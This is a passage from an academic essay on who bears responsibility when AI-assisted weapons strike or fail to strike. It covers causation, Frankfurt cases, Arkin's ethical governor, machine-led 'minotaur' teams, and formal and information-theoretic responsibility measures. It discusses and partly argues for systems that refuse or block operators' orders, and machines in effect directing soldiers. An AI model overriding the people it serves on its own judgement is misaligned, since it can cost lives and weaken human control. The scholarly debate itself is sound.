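The operator made the right decision on good evidence and could not make the missile fly, so they are not to blame for the failed strike. They may still be to blame if they did nothing in the hour that followed, when they could have warned the base or asked another unit to attack the truck.

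The rocket crew killed the soldiers, but other people can still be responsible for the deaths. In a 1959 book, H.L.A. Hart and Honoré argued that a free and deliberate human act, intended to cause a harm, usually breaks the causal link between that harm and what other people did earlier. But the purpose of the strike was to stop such attacks, and Honoré points out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the law can hold people responsible for failing to prevent a harm they had a duty to prevent, even if we would not ordinarily say that they caused it. Just as a burglar's free choice does not excuse the guard who was supposed to keep burglars out, the rocket crew's choice does not excuse a developer who knew that the sensor confused equipment with people and told nobody.

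Often, though, nobody will have done anything wrong. Any block will stop some justified orders and let through some wrongful ones, and reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose operators give 1,000 justified orders and 50 wrongful ones. A cautious setting blocks 45 of the wrongful orders and 100 of the justified ones, while a looser setting blocks 30 wrongful orders and 20 justified ones. A commander who chooses the cautious setting prevents 15 more wrongful strikes but lets 80 more rocket trucks escape. Either choice could be reasonable, depending on how many people each kind of mistake is likely to kill.

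Even if the choice was reasonable, the commander can still bear responsibility for its results. Honoré describes a form of legal responsibility that comes from bearing a risk, as when an employer must pay for harm that an employee causes at work. The employer need not have caused the harm. An army could hold commanders responsible on similar terms for the blocks they choose.

### A missile sent to another truck

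Under alteration, the operator aims at the rocket truck, but the system sends the missile to the villagers' truck instead. The operator attempted something legitimate, so if they are to blame for the deaths, it must be because of the risk they took in giving this system any order. Alteration also happens outside weapons systems. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands.

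On Hart and Honoré's theory, an intervening act that is deliberate and intended to cause the harm breaks the causal link between the order and the deaths, and so does an intervening abnormal event or coincidence. Honoré gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path is responsible if the walker slips and falls in, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, we would naturally attribute the injury to the passer-by. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports both of the theory's main principles, that people pick out abnormal events and free choices as causes.

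A human gunner who received the operator's order and deliberately fired at the villagers would be like the passer-by. The operator would bear little responsibility unless they had reason to expect the gunner to do this. But if Wood is right that targeting systems are not agents, the system made no free choice, and its change to the order can break the link to the operator only if that change was abnormal. In that case, replacing the gunner with a machine makes it harder for the operator to pass on responsibility.

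The theory could even count against the operator. Honoré contrasts later events with conditions that already existed when the person acted. If you carelessly hit someone who has an unusually thin skull, you are responsible for the injury, however rare such skulls are. The software's tendency to switch targets existed when the operator gave the order, so it seems similar to a thin skull. But the switch itself happened afterwards, in response to new camera data. The theory has no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Its critics object to this kind of vagueness and would rather ask directly who should bear the risk. One proposal is to place it on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. Here, that is probably the commander or the manufacturer, who could have made the system require confirmation before changing targets. The operator could avoid the risk only by not ordering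 strikes.

Whether the operator foresaw the switch matters because foresight affects how abnormal the switch was and helps to supply the knowledge that blame requires. An operator has a full excuse if nobody told them that the system could change targets, but not if they have seen it do so twice this week and give the order without checking for other vehicles nearby. In the second case, the deaths are exactly the type of harm that made the order risky, which lawyers call harm "within the risk".

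Foreseeing the deaths is still not the same as intending them, and taking the risk may be justified if the rockets are about to hit a town. According to a theory long dominant in German civil law, an act causes a harm only if it significantly raised the probability of that harm. That probability depends on whose information we use, and Honoré notes that deciding which facts to include in the calculation is a matter of policy. The order may have been almost harmless judged by what the operator knew, but dangerous judged by the manufacturer's test results. This is a reason to blame the manufacturer for keeping the results to itself.

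An operator who knows that the system sometimes switches targets is like an officer who fires an inaccurate gun, because both accept a known chance of hitting the wrong thing. Sparrow agrees that officers should answer for shells that land off target. But a shell that misses usually lands on empty ground, whereas a system that switches targets always picks another vehicle. Suppose a gun misses one time in 20 and one miss in 100 hits civilians, so that one shot in 2,000 hits civilians. If the system switches targets only one time in 50, but a third of the trucks it picks are harmless, one order in 150 destroys a harmless truck. An operator who knows only that the system fails less often than artillery has therefore badly underestimated the risk.

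### A machine that only stands ready

In the last variant, the operator knows there are villagers in the covered truck and orders a strike on it. The system carries out the order unchanged. Because of an undiscovered fault, it would have struck the truck whatever the operator had ordered, even if told to hold fire, so the operator could not have saved the villagers.

Many philosophers used to accept the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The principle seems to explain, for instance, why we do not blame people for what they do under hypnosis. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that the principle is false, because something can make an action unavoidable without playing any part in why the person does it.

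Frankfurt starts with a man called Jones, who decides to do something and is then threatened with a terrible penalty if he does not do it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts only out of fear, he is not responsible for the act. If he would have given in to the threat but in fact acts for his original reasons, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

One could object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the punishment. So Frankfurt replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action and can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps from a twitch in his face. If Jones is about to decide on something else, Black will make him decide on that action by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain. In the example, Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes.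 Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. Frankfurt says in a footnote that the case would work equally well with a machine programmed to do what Black does.

Frankfurt proposes a different principle, that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This explains why a device that alters an order differs from one that merely stands ready to. When the system alters the order, the villagers die because of that change, without which the missile would have hit the rocket truck. When the system only stands ready, the operator would still have given the same order for the same reasons without the fault, and the same people would have died. The operator cannot use the fault as an excuse, since it had no effect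 on what they did.

### Replies to Frankfurt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) surveys the main replies. Some philosophers say that Jones could have done otherwise in the sense that matters. A man stranded in the wilderness without a car can still drive, in the sense that he knows how. Jones likewise keeps his general ability to decide differently, because Black never intervenes. Frankfurt's supporters answer that the principle traditionally required an alternative that Jones could have taken in the situation he was in.

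Others argue that Black leaves Jones a small alternative, a "flicker of freedom". Jones could have failed to do the deed on his own, in which case Black would have made him do it. The usual reply is that this alternative is too slight to explain why Jones is responsible, since he would then have been acting under Black's control.

An influential objection concerns the sign that tells Black what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, then what Jones will do is already fixed, and many defenders of the principle will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide otherwise after giving the sign. Derk Pereboom tries to escape this dilemma with the case of Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe will not change his mind unless a strong moral reason occurs to him, and perhaps not even then. A device in his brain would make him cheat if such a reason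 occurred to him. None does, and he cheats on his own. Nothing fixed his decision in advance, but he could not have decided to be honest without first setting off the device. Other philosophers drop the sign and imagine that something has blocked every other path in Jones's brain. Critics suspect that this is just a way of causing the decision.

These disagreements do not follow the usual division over free will. A compatibilist thinks that people can be responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* is by a compatibilist who nevertheless thinks Frankfurt's argument is bad. John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that people who reject compatibilism can still agree with Frankfurt.

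The faulty targeting system avoids some of these difficulties. It needs no sign, because it can wait for the order. It also does not affect what the operator decides, so the operator could have ordered something else, and even a defender of the principle can blame them for the order they gave. John Locke described a similar case, in which a man happily stays in a room without knowing that somebody has locked it, and could have decided to try to leave even though he would have failed.

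Whether the operator is responsible for the deaths is disputed. Peter van Inwagen defended a principle that people are responsible for a consequence only if they could have prevented it, which would mean the operator is not responsible. Some formal models include a similar condition. William Rowe disagrees with van Inwagen. In his example, a train is heading for a safe stopping place when you throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, someone else would have thrown the switch if you had not. Rowe thinks you caused the dog's death and are responsible for it, even though you could not have prevented it. His view also seems to fit the operator's case better, since the operator knowingly gave the order that killed the villagers. It would be strange if a fault that made no difference to what happened could reduce this to a failed attempt.

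Failures to act seem to work differently. In another of van Inwagen's examples, Bob sees someone attacking a man outside his house and decides not to phone the police, unaware that every phone in the city is out of order. Bob is to blame for not trying, but apparently not for failing to call the police. The operator who decided not to press a disconnected stop button was in the same position. So an operator can be responsible for the deaths in an unavoidable strike if they ordered it, but may not be if they only failed to veto it.

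This contrast is controversial. Fischer and Mark Ravizza defended it in 1991 and later withdrew it. One problem case is a lazy lifeguard who never considers saving a swimmer, but who would have frozen with fear if he had considered it. He seems responsible for his failure, though he could not have made the rescue. But his fear, like Black, is a hidden obstacle inside his own decision-making, whereas the dead phones and the disconnected button are obstacles in the outside world. The contrast may therefore still hold for operators with broken equipment.

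### Arkin's governor and responsibility advisor

In the cases so far, an operator gives one order and the system blocks it, changes it or carries it out. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a process with more steps, in which humans approve rules, a machine enforces them and humans can override the machine. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a prototype from around 2009 in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. They reject Sparrow's view that nobody could fairly bear responsibility for autonomous weapons, and think the solution is for people to accept responsibility explicitly.

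Before a mission, a program called the responsibility advisor takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, and a server checks these details.
2. The operator selects a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program displays the mission's obligations, which are rules requiring the robot to use force against certain targets. The operator accepts them one by one, and after each one sees related cases from the news.
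4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these one by one too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor passes these rules to the "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's other software and its weapons. When that software proposes an attack, the governor first checks whether the attack would break any prohibition, then whether any obligation requires it. Arkin and colleagues hold that a killing must be both permitted by law and required by the mission. Finally, the governor looks for a weapon and a release point that would keep the harm to civilians and buildings acceptably low. It blocks the attack if any of these checks fails. One test scenario recreates a 2006 event in which Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The rules oblige the robot to attack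 the fighters but forbid it to attack cultural property, so it does not fire.

People can override the governor in either direction, but not equally easily.

| Governor's setting | Override? | Result | What the override takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Robot cannot fire | |
| Do not fire | Yes | Robot can fire | Two people with codes, after the operator has acknowledged each rule the strike would break |
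| Fire | No | Robot can fire | |
| Fire | Yes | Robot cannot fire | One operator, immediately |

When people override a prohibition by the governor, the system reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. The robot then no longer counts as autonomous. It becomes an extension of the people who overrode the governor, and they must accept all responsibility for what follows. Arkin and colleagues allow overrides because Michael Walzer's theory of just war lets leaders break the rules when they face an "imminent catastrophe". But they do not generally recommend overriding the governor, and suggest that designers might leave out the override so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

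That last claim is too strong, because the governor can also approve a wrongful strike if the robot misidentifies its target. Arkin and colleagues keep machine learning out of the governor's rules so that people can inspect them, which is a fair answer to Matthias as far as the rules go. In the original truck case, however, the rules were sound, but the system mistook villagers for a rocket crew. An operator who had ticked a box beside "do not attack civilians" would not have learned how often the system makes such mistakes. The operator's approval would also be hours old by the time of the strike, as with any order given long in advance.

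The advisor is good at recording who accepted responsibility, but typing a name, like accepting a post at the console, does not help anyone recognise a mistaken strike. Arkin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem about responsibility. They tested whether it displayed the right rules, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user, but did not yet know whether it made people follow the law more closely. If operators learn to click through the boxes, their typed names will mainly help investigators find someone to blame. The two-person override is more promising because it requires two people to decide about a particular strike just after reading the reasons against it.

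### Should machines refuse orders?

Arkin and colleagues ask whether an armed robot should refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They see no reason to expect less of a robot than of a soldier, who has to obey only lawful orders. A robot has no need to defend itself, so it can put civilians' lives ahead of its own survival, which few soldiers could do. Refusal also protects operators by stopping them from doing something terrible in anger or haste. Overriding a refusal takes two people, so anyone who wants to commit a war crime has to find an accomplice and leave a record.

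The comparison with soldiers has limits, though. A soldier who refuses an order has understood it and judged it to be wrong, whereas a robot that blocks an order is following rules that other people wrote earlier. Its refusal is a disagreement between the operator and those people, who are not there to see the truck. Arkin and colleagues partly accept this, since they give great responsibility to those who write the rules and those who translate them into code. Rules written calmly by lawyers may well be better than a frightened operator's judgement. But a government that planned a massacre could leave out the rule against it, and its robots would then obey orders that some human soldiers would refuse.

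Blocking a strike can also get people killed, as it did at the base. An enemy who learns the rules can exploit them by parking rocket trucks in cemeteries. These objections are weaker when the rule is easy to check and the strike can wait, for example when the target is next to a hospital marked on every map. They are stronger when the block depends on uncertain recognition and the operator has better evidence, such as a report from a patrol that can see into the truck. The operator then needs a quick way to override the block, and requiring a superior's code may take too long.

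### When machines give the orders

In all of these arrangements, humans give orders to machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse to become common. The defence analyst Paul Scharre used the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, as an image for humans directing machines in war. Sparrow and Henschke think the minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body, is often a better image, because AI is improving faster at thinking than robots are at moving through mud or loading guns. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already tell workers what to fetch and where to find it. An army could similarly have software choose the targets while soldiers carry and load the weapons.

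A machine can end up in charge without anyone deciding that it should be. A headset might at first only advise soldiers about threats. Once its advice is usually better than their own judgement, a soldier who ignores it endangers the whole squad, so the advice in effect becomes an order. People also tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Sparrow and Henschke therefore suspect that some weapons with a human "in the loop", such as C-RAM, are already minotaurs, with the machine in charge.

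Sparrow and Henschke think there is a strong moral case for such teams, which could win battles, reduce friendly fire and save soldiers' lives. One possible objection is that a machine cannot respect soldiers as people, and another is that being subject to its arbitrary power is a kind of domination. Sparrow and Henschke take both seriously, but find it hard to state them without also counting against human generals, who send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes too. They still sense something wrong in giving machines this authority. They add that if it is wrong for machines to tell people what to do, it is hard to see how letting machines kill people could be permissible.

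Minotaurs also make it harder for humans to refuse. According to the military doctrine that Arkin and colleagues cite, following orders is a defence unless the soldier knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. A soldier loading a gun that software has aimed at a distant road often can't tell whether the order is lawful, and so has a good excuse if the shell hits villagers. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will assign responsibility to a human further up the chain of command, regardless of who is morally responsible. Whether that person deserves the blame depends on what they could have foreseen when they put the machine in charge.

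## Formal models of who could have prevented the harm

Many judgements about the truck case depend on whether someone could have prevented the deaths. Logicians and computer scientists have made this question precise by modelling a decision as a game in which agents take turns. Anyone who knows the rules and the moves can work out who is responsible, then swap the agents' places in the order and see how responsibility changes.

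### Having a strategy

An extensive form game is a tree. At each fork, one agent chooses a branch, and each path ends in an outcome. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) calls an agent counterfactually responsible for a harm if the harm happened and, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.

She writes win_a(X) for the set of points in the tree from which agent a can guarantee an outcome in X. You find these points by working back from the end. Every outcome in X belongs to the set. A fork where a chooses belongs if at least one branch leads to a point in the set, and a fork where someone else chooses belongs only if every branch does. If X is the set of outcomes in which the villagers die, then a is counterfactually responsible for their deaths when they die and the path to that outcome passed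 through a point in win_a(not-X). Papers in this field usually credit the underlying principle to Frankfurt, who stated it in order to reject it.

Shi's main example is Barry Beach. A Montana court found him guilty of killing 17-year-old Kim Nees and in 1984 sentenced him to 100 years in prison without parole. In 2014 his lawyer petitioned for clemency, which the Governor could grant only after a state board recommended it.

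Beach's release requires both the Board and the Governor to agree, whichever decides first. If the Board first recommends clemency and the Governor then grants it, both are counterfactually responsible for the release, since either could have stopped it. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, only the Governor is counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison, because the Board could not make the Governor agree. If the Governor decides first, the Governor cannot guarantee Beach's release, since the Board might still refuse, and so is not counterfactually responsible if Beach stays in prison. If the Governor agrees and the Board then refuses, the Board is counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison.

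This definition has trouble with the simplest case, in which the Board decides first and refuses. The Board's refusal settles the matter, but nobody is counterfactually responsible under the definition, because the Board could not have guaranteed Beach's release and the Governor never had a say.

Shi therefore adds responsibility for "seeing to" an outcome. An agent sees to an outcome if the agent could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last chance of anything else. The Board meets all three conditions when it refuses. The first two conditions exclude, for example, a doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and gives a certain cure on the seventh. The cure removed any chance of death, but the patient could have died earlier in the week, so the doctor deserves no praise for seeing to the recovery. Shi also avoids judging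 people by their plans, so if the Board refuses first, a Governor who secretly intended to refuse as well has done nothing.

With only two agents, Shi proves, somebody is always responsible in at least one of these senses for any outcome that was not inevitable.

### The truck case under three rules

Suppose that the operator and the targeting system each favour a strike on the villagers' truck or hold back, and that whoever decides second knows what the other chose. Suppose also, for now, that the system is an agent like any other. Who could have prevented the harm then depends on the rule that determines which combinations of choices lead to a strike.

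Under approval, the veto and the machine block, the human and the machine must both agree. The veto is included because letting the countdown run out has the same effect as agreeing. If the missile hits the truck, both are counterfactually responsible, whichever decided first, since each could have stopped it. The model does not distinguish between acting and not acting, so the philosophical dispute about whether silence is as bad as approval does not arise in it.

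Under another rule, either the operator or the system can fire alone, for example when the operator has a launch key and the system runs in automatic mode. If the first to decide holds back and the second then fires, only the second is counterfactually responsible. If the first fires, neither is, because the first could not have guaranteed that the second would hold back, and the second could no longer prevent the harm.

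Under the last rule, the second choice determines the outcome, so only whoever makes it is responsible. Alteration works this way as long as the only decision is which truck the missile hits. But if the system could not have launched anything without an order, the operator could have saved the villagers by giving none, and is therefore also responsible under the model.

| If the missile hits the villagers | Operator decides first | System decides first |
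|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | Both | Both |
| Either can fire; the first to decide fires | Nobody | Nobody |
| Either can fire; only the second fires | System | Operator |
| Last word decides | System | Operator |

Most writers think that a targeting system cannot bear blame. Removing the system from the table leaves the operator solely responsible when both must agree (top row), whichever of them decides first. When the last decision prevails (bottom row), the operator is responsible if the operator decides last, and nobody is responsible if the system does. On this definition, order therefore matters only when the last decision prevails.

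The results change if the harm is a failure to strike, as when the system blocked a justified order and the rocket crew then killed four soldiers. If both agents must approve a strike, either can cause that failure alone. The system is counterfactually responsible for the failure if it blocks the operator's order, but nobody is if the operator holds back first. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) has a similar example with three agents and a missile launch. All three are responsible if the launch goes ahead, because each could have prevented it, but in one outcome no retaliatory strike follows and none of them is responsible. An army that requires more people to agree will make it easier to find someone responsible for a wrongful strike, but harder to find someone responsible for a failure to strike.

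### Gaps, diffusion and second-order responsibility

Making agents take turns can reduce the number of responsibility gaps. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) imagine two factories beside a river, each with 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The case has the same structure as one in which either agent can fire a weapon. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, so nobody is counterfactually responsible when one or both of them pollute. If factory B decides after seeing factory A's choice, B is responsible when A holds back and B pollutes. This reduces the number of harmful combinations of choices for which nobody is responsible from three to two. Give-way signs similarly settle which driver has to react to the other.

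A responsibility gap remains when A pollutes first. But A could have prevented this gap, because if A had not polluted, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They compare it to a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer who did not do the work, the reviewer is responsible, but if the chair assigned nobody, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer.

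In the truck case, when either can fire, an operator who fires first has second-order responsibility for the strike. This is an indirect way to describe the responsibility of someone who launched a missile at a family. Shi's account is more natural. It says the operator saw to the strike, because the operator could guarantee it from the start and did so.

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, somebody is always responsible at some order up to the nth. Suppose there are three factories, each able to kill the fish alone. If A pollutes first, nobody has first- or second-order responsibility, but A has third-order responsibility. The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm together. If A holds back and then B and C both pollute, that group is B and C. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then each blame the other, whereas only B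 has second-order responsibility.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) also describes the opposite of a responsibility gap, called diffusion, in which more than one agent is counterfactually responsible for the same harm. The paper shows how order matters with the example of a dance team that must send a woman and a man in matching costumes to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting each other and Ann matches neither man, there is a gap, because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles are both responsible, because each could have matched her. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible, because she could have matched either man.

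Having agents take turns cannot remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when they choose at once, because agents who could each prevent the harm then can still do so in sequence. Diffusion is therefore inherent in approval and the veto if the system counts as an agent. Jiang and Naumov think diffusion is undesirable because people leave it to others to act. That is a real risk, but so is relying on one person to notice a mistake. Arkin's two-person override creates diffusion on purpose, and the override would be worse with only one person.

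### The commander who could have withheld the system

Suppose the commander first decides whether to deploy the system, and no strike can happen without it. The commander could then have guaranteed that the villagers lived, and is counterfactually responsible for the strike under all three rules. This closes the responsibility gap that arises when the machine decides last.

Often, though, withholding the system would not have guaranteed that the victims survived, because the operator might have had an ordinary missile and fired that instead. The commander then isn't counterfactually responsible for the deaths, but may be responsible for the gap in responsibility. If only humans can bear responsibility, deploying a system that makes the final decision leaves nobody responsible for the strike, whereas an operator with an ordinary missile would have decided alone and been responsible.

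In the Beach case, the Legislature was a commander of this kind. The Governor supported clemency, but the Board had made clear that it would refuse. In December 2014, legislators introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency alone. Suppose that the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then refused clemency. On Shi's definitions, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison. The Board would no longer count as having seen to it that he stayed there, because it could not guarantee that result at the start, when the Legislature might still have bypassed the Board. But the Legislature would have been responsible for the gap, because under the bill the Governor alone would have been responsible, whether clemency was granted or refused. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency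 that November.

Shi suggests that higher-order responsibility is useful when an agent who affects the outcome is not a proper subject of responsibility. She compares the designers of autonomous agents to the guardians of children who commit crimes. Jiang and Naumov say in a footnote that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

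However, adding the commander can remove the operator's responsibility under these definitions. Suppose again that there can be no strike without the system, that either the operator or the system can fire, and that the operator knowingly fires at the villagers. Without the commander in the game, the operator saw to the strike. With the commander, the operator could not guarantee the strike from the start, since the commander might have withheld the weapon. The operator is not counterfactually responsible either, because the system might have fired anyway. The definitions cannot be right as an account of blame if they give a deliberate killer no responsibility for the deaths merely because somebody else could have stopped the killer earlier.

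### Checking a whole design

You can work all this out by hand for three agents, but if 30 people and programs each make one yes-or-no decision, there are more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov ask how hard it is to check a design described by a compact logical formula, such as "strike if the system marks the truck and either the operator or the commander agrees".

A design has no gaps if, for *every* combination of choices that ends in harm, *some* agent had a choice that would have prevented it against *every* choice open to those who decide later. This nesting makes checking for gaps Π₃-complete. Ruling out diffusion is Π₂-complete, one level easier. Oddly, checking that a design has neither gaps nor diffusion is also Π₂-complete, and so easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone. Checking whether somebody is always responsible at some order up to n is Π₂ₙ₊₁-complete,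 so each extra order adds two levels.

No known method is fast for every design, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. These results concern the worst case, and many designs will be easy to check. Shi shows that if the whole tree is written out, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the tree and the length of the question. But the tree for 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion ends. An army could reasonably check the procedure for one console this way, but it should not expect a general tool that can certify any large network of sensors, programs and staff.

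### What "could have guaranteed" gets wrong

Counterfactual responsibility requires that the agent could have guaranteed preventing the harm, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the operator sees the villagers and can send a stop signal that will reach the missile 999 times in 1,000, but does not send it. If the model includes the radio link as something that can fail, the operator could not have guaranteed that the villagers would live, and so is not counterfactually responsible for their deaths. Hardly anyone would accept this as an excuse. Jiang and Naumov mention work by Braham and van Hees in which the test is instead whether an agent passed up the action most effective in preventing the harm. The operator is responsible under that test.

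The definition can also be too harsh. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked when a traffic light turned yellow, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. In their model, each driver can brake or continue, but the lorry is too heavy to stop in time, so the vehicles collide whenever the uncle brakes. Only he could have guaranteed that there was no collision, so he alone is responsible under this definition, although he was trying to obey the law. The model leaves out anything that happened before the light changed, such as how closely the lorry driver had chosen to follow.

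The operator with a 20-second countdown and a screen showing only "rocket carrier" is in much the same position as the uncle. The stop button worked, so the operator is counterfactually responsible. The cook is too, if the tree includes a point where the cook can pull out the cable. The definition takes no account of duty or whether there was any reason to suspect that the truck carried people. Shi leaves for later work the games in which agents lack information, and notes that a result she used to rule out gaps between two agents does not hold in such games.

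Other formal measures give degrees of responsibility instead of a yes or no. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys several. On a measure by Chockler and Halpern, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's choice decisive. If the operator and the system each send a missile at the truck, removing either one alone would not have changed the outcome. Without the system's missile, the operator's would have been decisive, so N is 1 and the operator's degree of responsibility is one half. The Shapley value, which economists use to divide a cost fairly, averages the difference an agent makes over every order in which the agents could join in. When both must agree, it gives the operator and the system half each, regardless of who decided first, though neither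 measure's result means that the operator deserves half the blame.

### Measuring the operator's share

Baier and colleagues distinguish backward-looking measures, which explain a past event, from forward-looking ones, which describe how much influence an agent has in general. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a forward-looking measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It is the share of a human and a machine's joint results that comes from the human alone. They call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral responsibility and legal liability.

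The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a coin with two heads has none. In general,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Let Y be the system's classification of a target and X the choice of an operator who has the final say. The operator's share is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

Here H(X|Y) is how uncertain you would still be about the operator's choice if you knew the system's classification. If the operator always follows the system, no uncertainty is left and the share is 0. If the operator's choices are independent of the system's classifications, the share is 1.

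Suppose that the system recommends a strike half the time, and that the operator follows it 80% of the time, whichever way it classifies the target. H(X) is one bit, and

H(X|Y) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72.

The operator's share is 72%, but it is 29% for an operator who follows the system 95% of the time. Occasional disagreements are hard to predict and so carry a lot of information, which is why both figures may seem high.

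These operators can also strike targets that the system has not marked, as Douer and Meyer assume in their weapon example. Under approval in the truck case, the operator can only accept or reject the 135 of every 1,000 trucks that the system marks. An operator who approves 80% of these proposals has a share of 20%, and one who approves 95% has a share of 7%. The share therefore depends on what the operator has the power to do as well as on how often the operator agrees with the system.

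Douer and Meyer note that approval and veto can get the same responsibility score if you ignore time, because the same information passes between human and machine. They then model a perfectly rational operator. For both the operator and the system, they measure the ability to tell targets from non-targets by how many standard deviations apart targets and non-targets appear. When the system is much better at this, the operator still has the final say but seldom has a good reason to overrule it. The operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% if the system is more than twice as good, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good.

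The operator's share rises again if the system's designers had different priorities from the operator's. An operator who cares much more about sparing civilians than the designers did should rely on the system less, even if it recognises targets better than the operator does. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, a large difference in priorities raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

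### How students used a machine's advice

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality-control workers and judged from the length of a rectangle on a screen whether a product was defective. Defective products tended to have longer rectangles, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the product. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

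In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with an accurate system and a less accurate one. For half of them, the lengths overlapped more, which made their own judgement less accurate. In the second experiment, 30 students with less accurate judgement used two accurate systems. One system's threshold for showing a red light was the threshold the students should have used in their own judgements. The other was set to miss so few defects that about half of its red lights were false alarms. Douer and Meyer compared the share their model predicted with the share they calculated from what students did. They also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they had relied on themselves rather than the system.

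| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate | Accurate, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate, different threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

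The correlation is 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured shares and the students' ratings. These correlations compare six averages, so they show that the model ranks the situations well, but not that its predicted shares are accurate. Less accurate students with an accurate system contributed more than three times what the model recommended. They overestimated their own judgement and would have done better by following the light.

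The ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. They also measured influence rather than guilt. When Douer and Meyer asked whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process", answers averaged 4.3 out of 7 even among less accurate students who had an accurate system, though a rational person's share would have been 12%. People seem to mean more by "responsible" than the formula measures.

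The task also differed from work at a command post. Most of the students were engineering undergraduates, nobody could get hurt, and they learned at once whether they had been right. Operators seldom get such feedback about a truck. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), another demonstration of the model, describes itself as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to later work.

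### What the score leaves out

Douer and Meyer hope their measure will expose jobs in which a human is present mainly to satisfy a regulation, and it seems well suited to that. If a weapon's designers calculate that even a perfect operator would have a share of 5%, they have good reason to expect a moral crumple zone.

This share is a poor measure of what a person deserves. An operator who ignores the system and decides about every truck by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. One who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of zero, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the operator's decision. An operator who wants to kill villagers and one who wants to protect them have the same share if they agree with the system equally often.

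The formula also needs care when the human decides first. In its general form, it counts toward the human's share only the uncertainty that remains once you know everything the machine did. If a machine carries out an operator's order exactly, and its final action counts as one of the things it did, no uncertainty remains and the operator's share is zero. Avoiding this requires separating what the machine contributed from what it only passed on.

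The score also does not distinguish someone who could not contribute from someone who did not bother. An operator with 20 seconds and a careless one with 20 minutes may both approve every strike. Each would then have a measured share of zero, but only the operator with 20 seconds has an excuse. Comparing each operator's share with the share the model predicts for a careful operator in the same job would reveal the difference, but only as an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer say that their measures cannot settle who was responsible for a single past event.

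## Commanders, law and military rules

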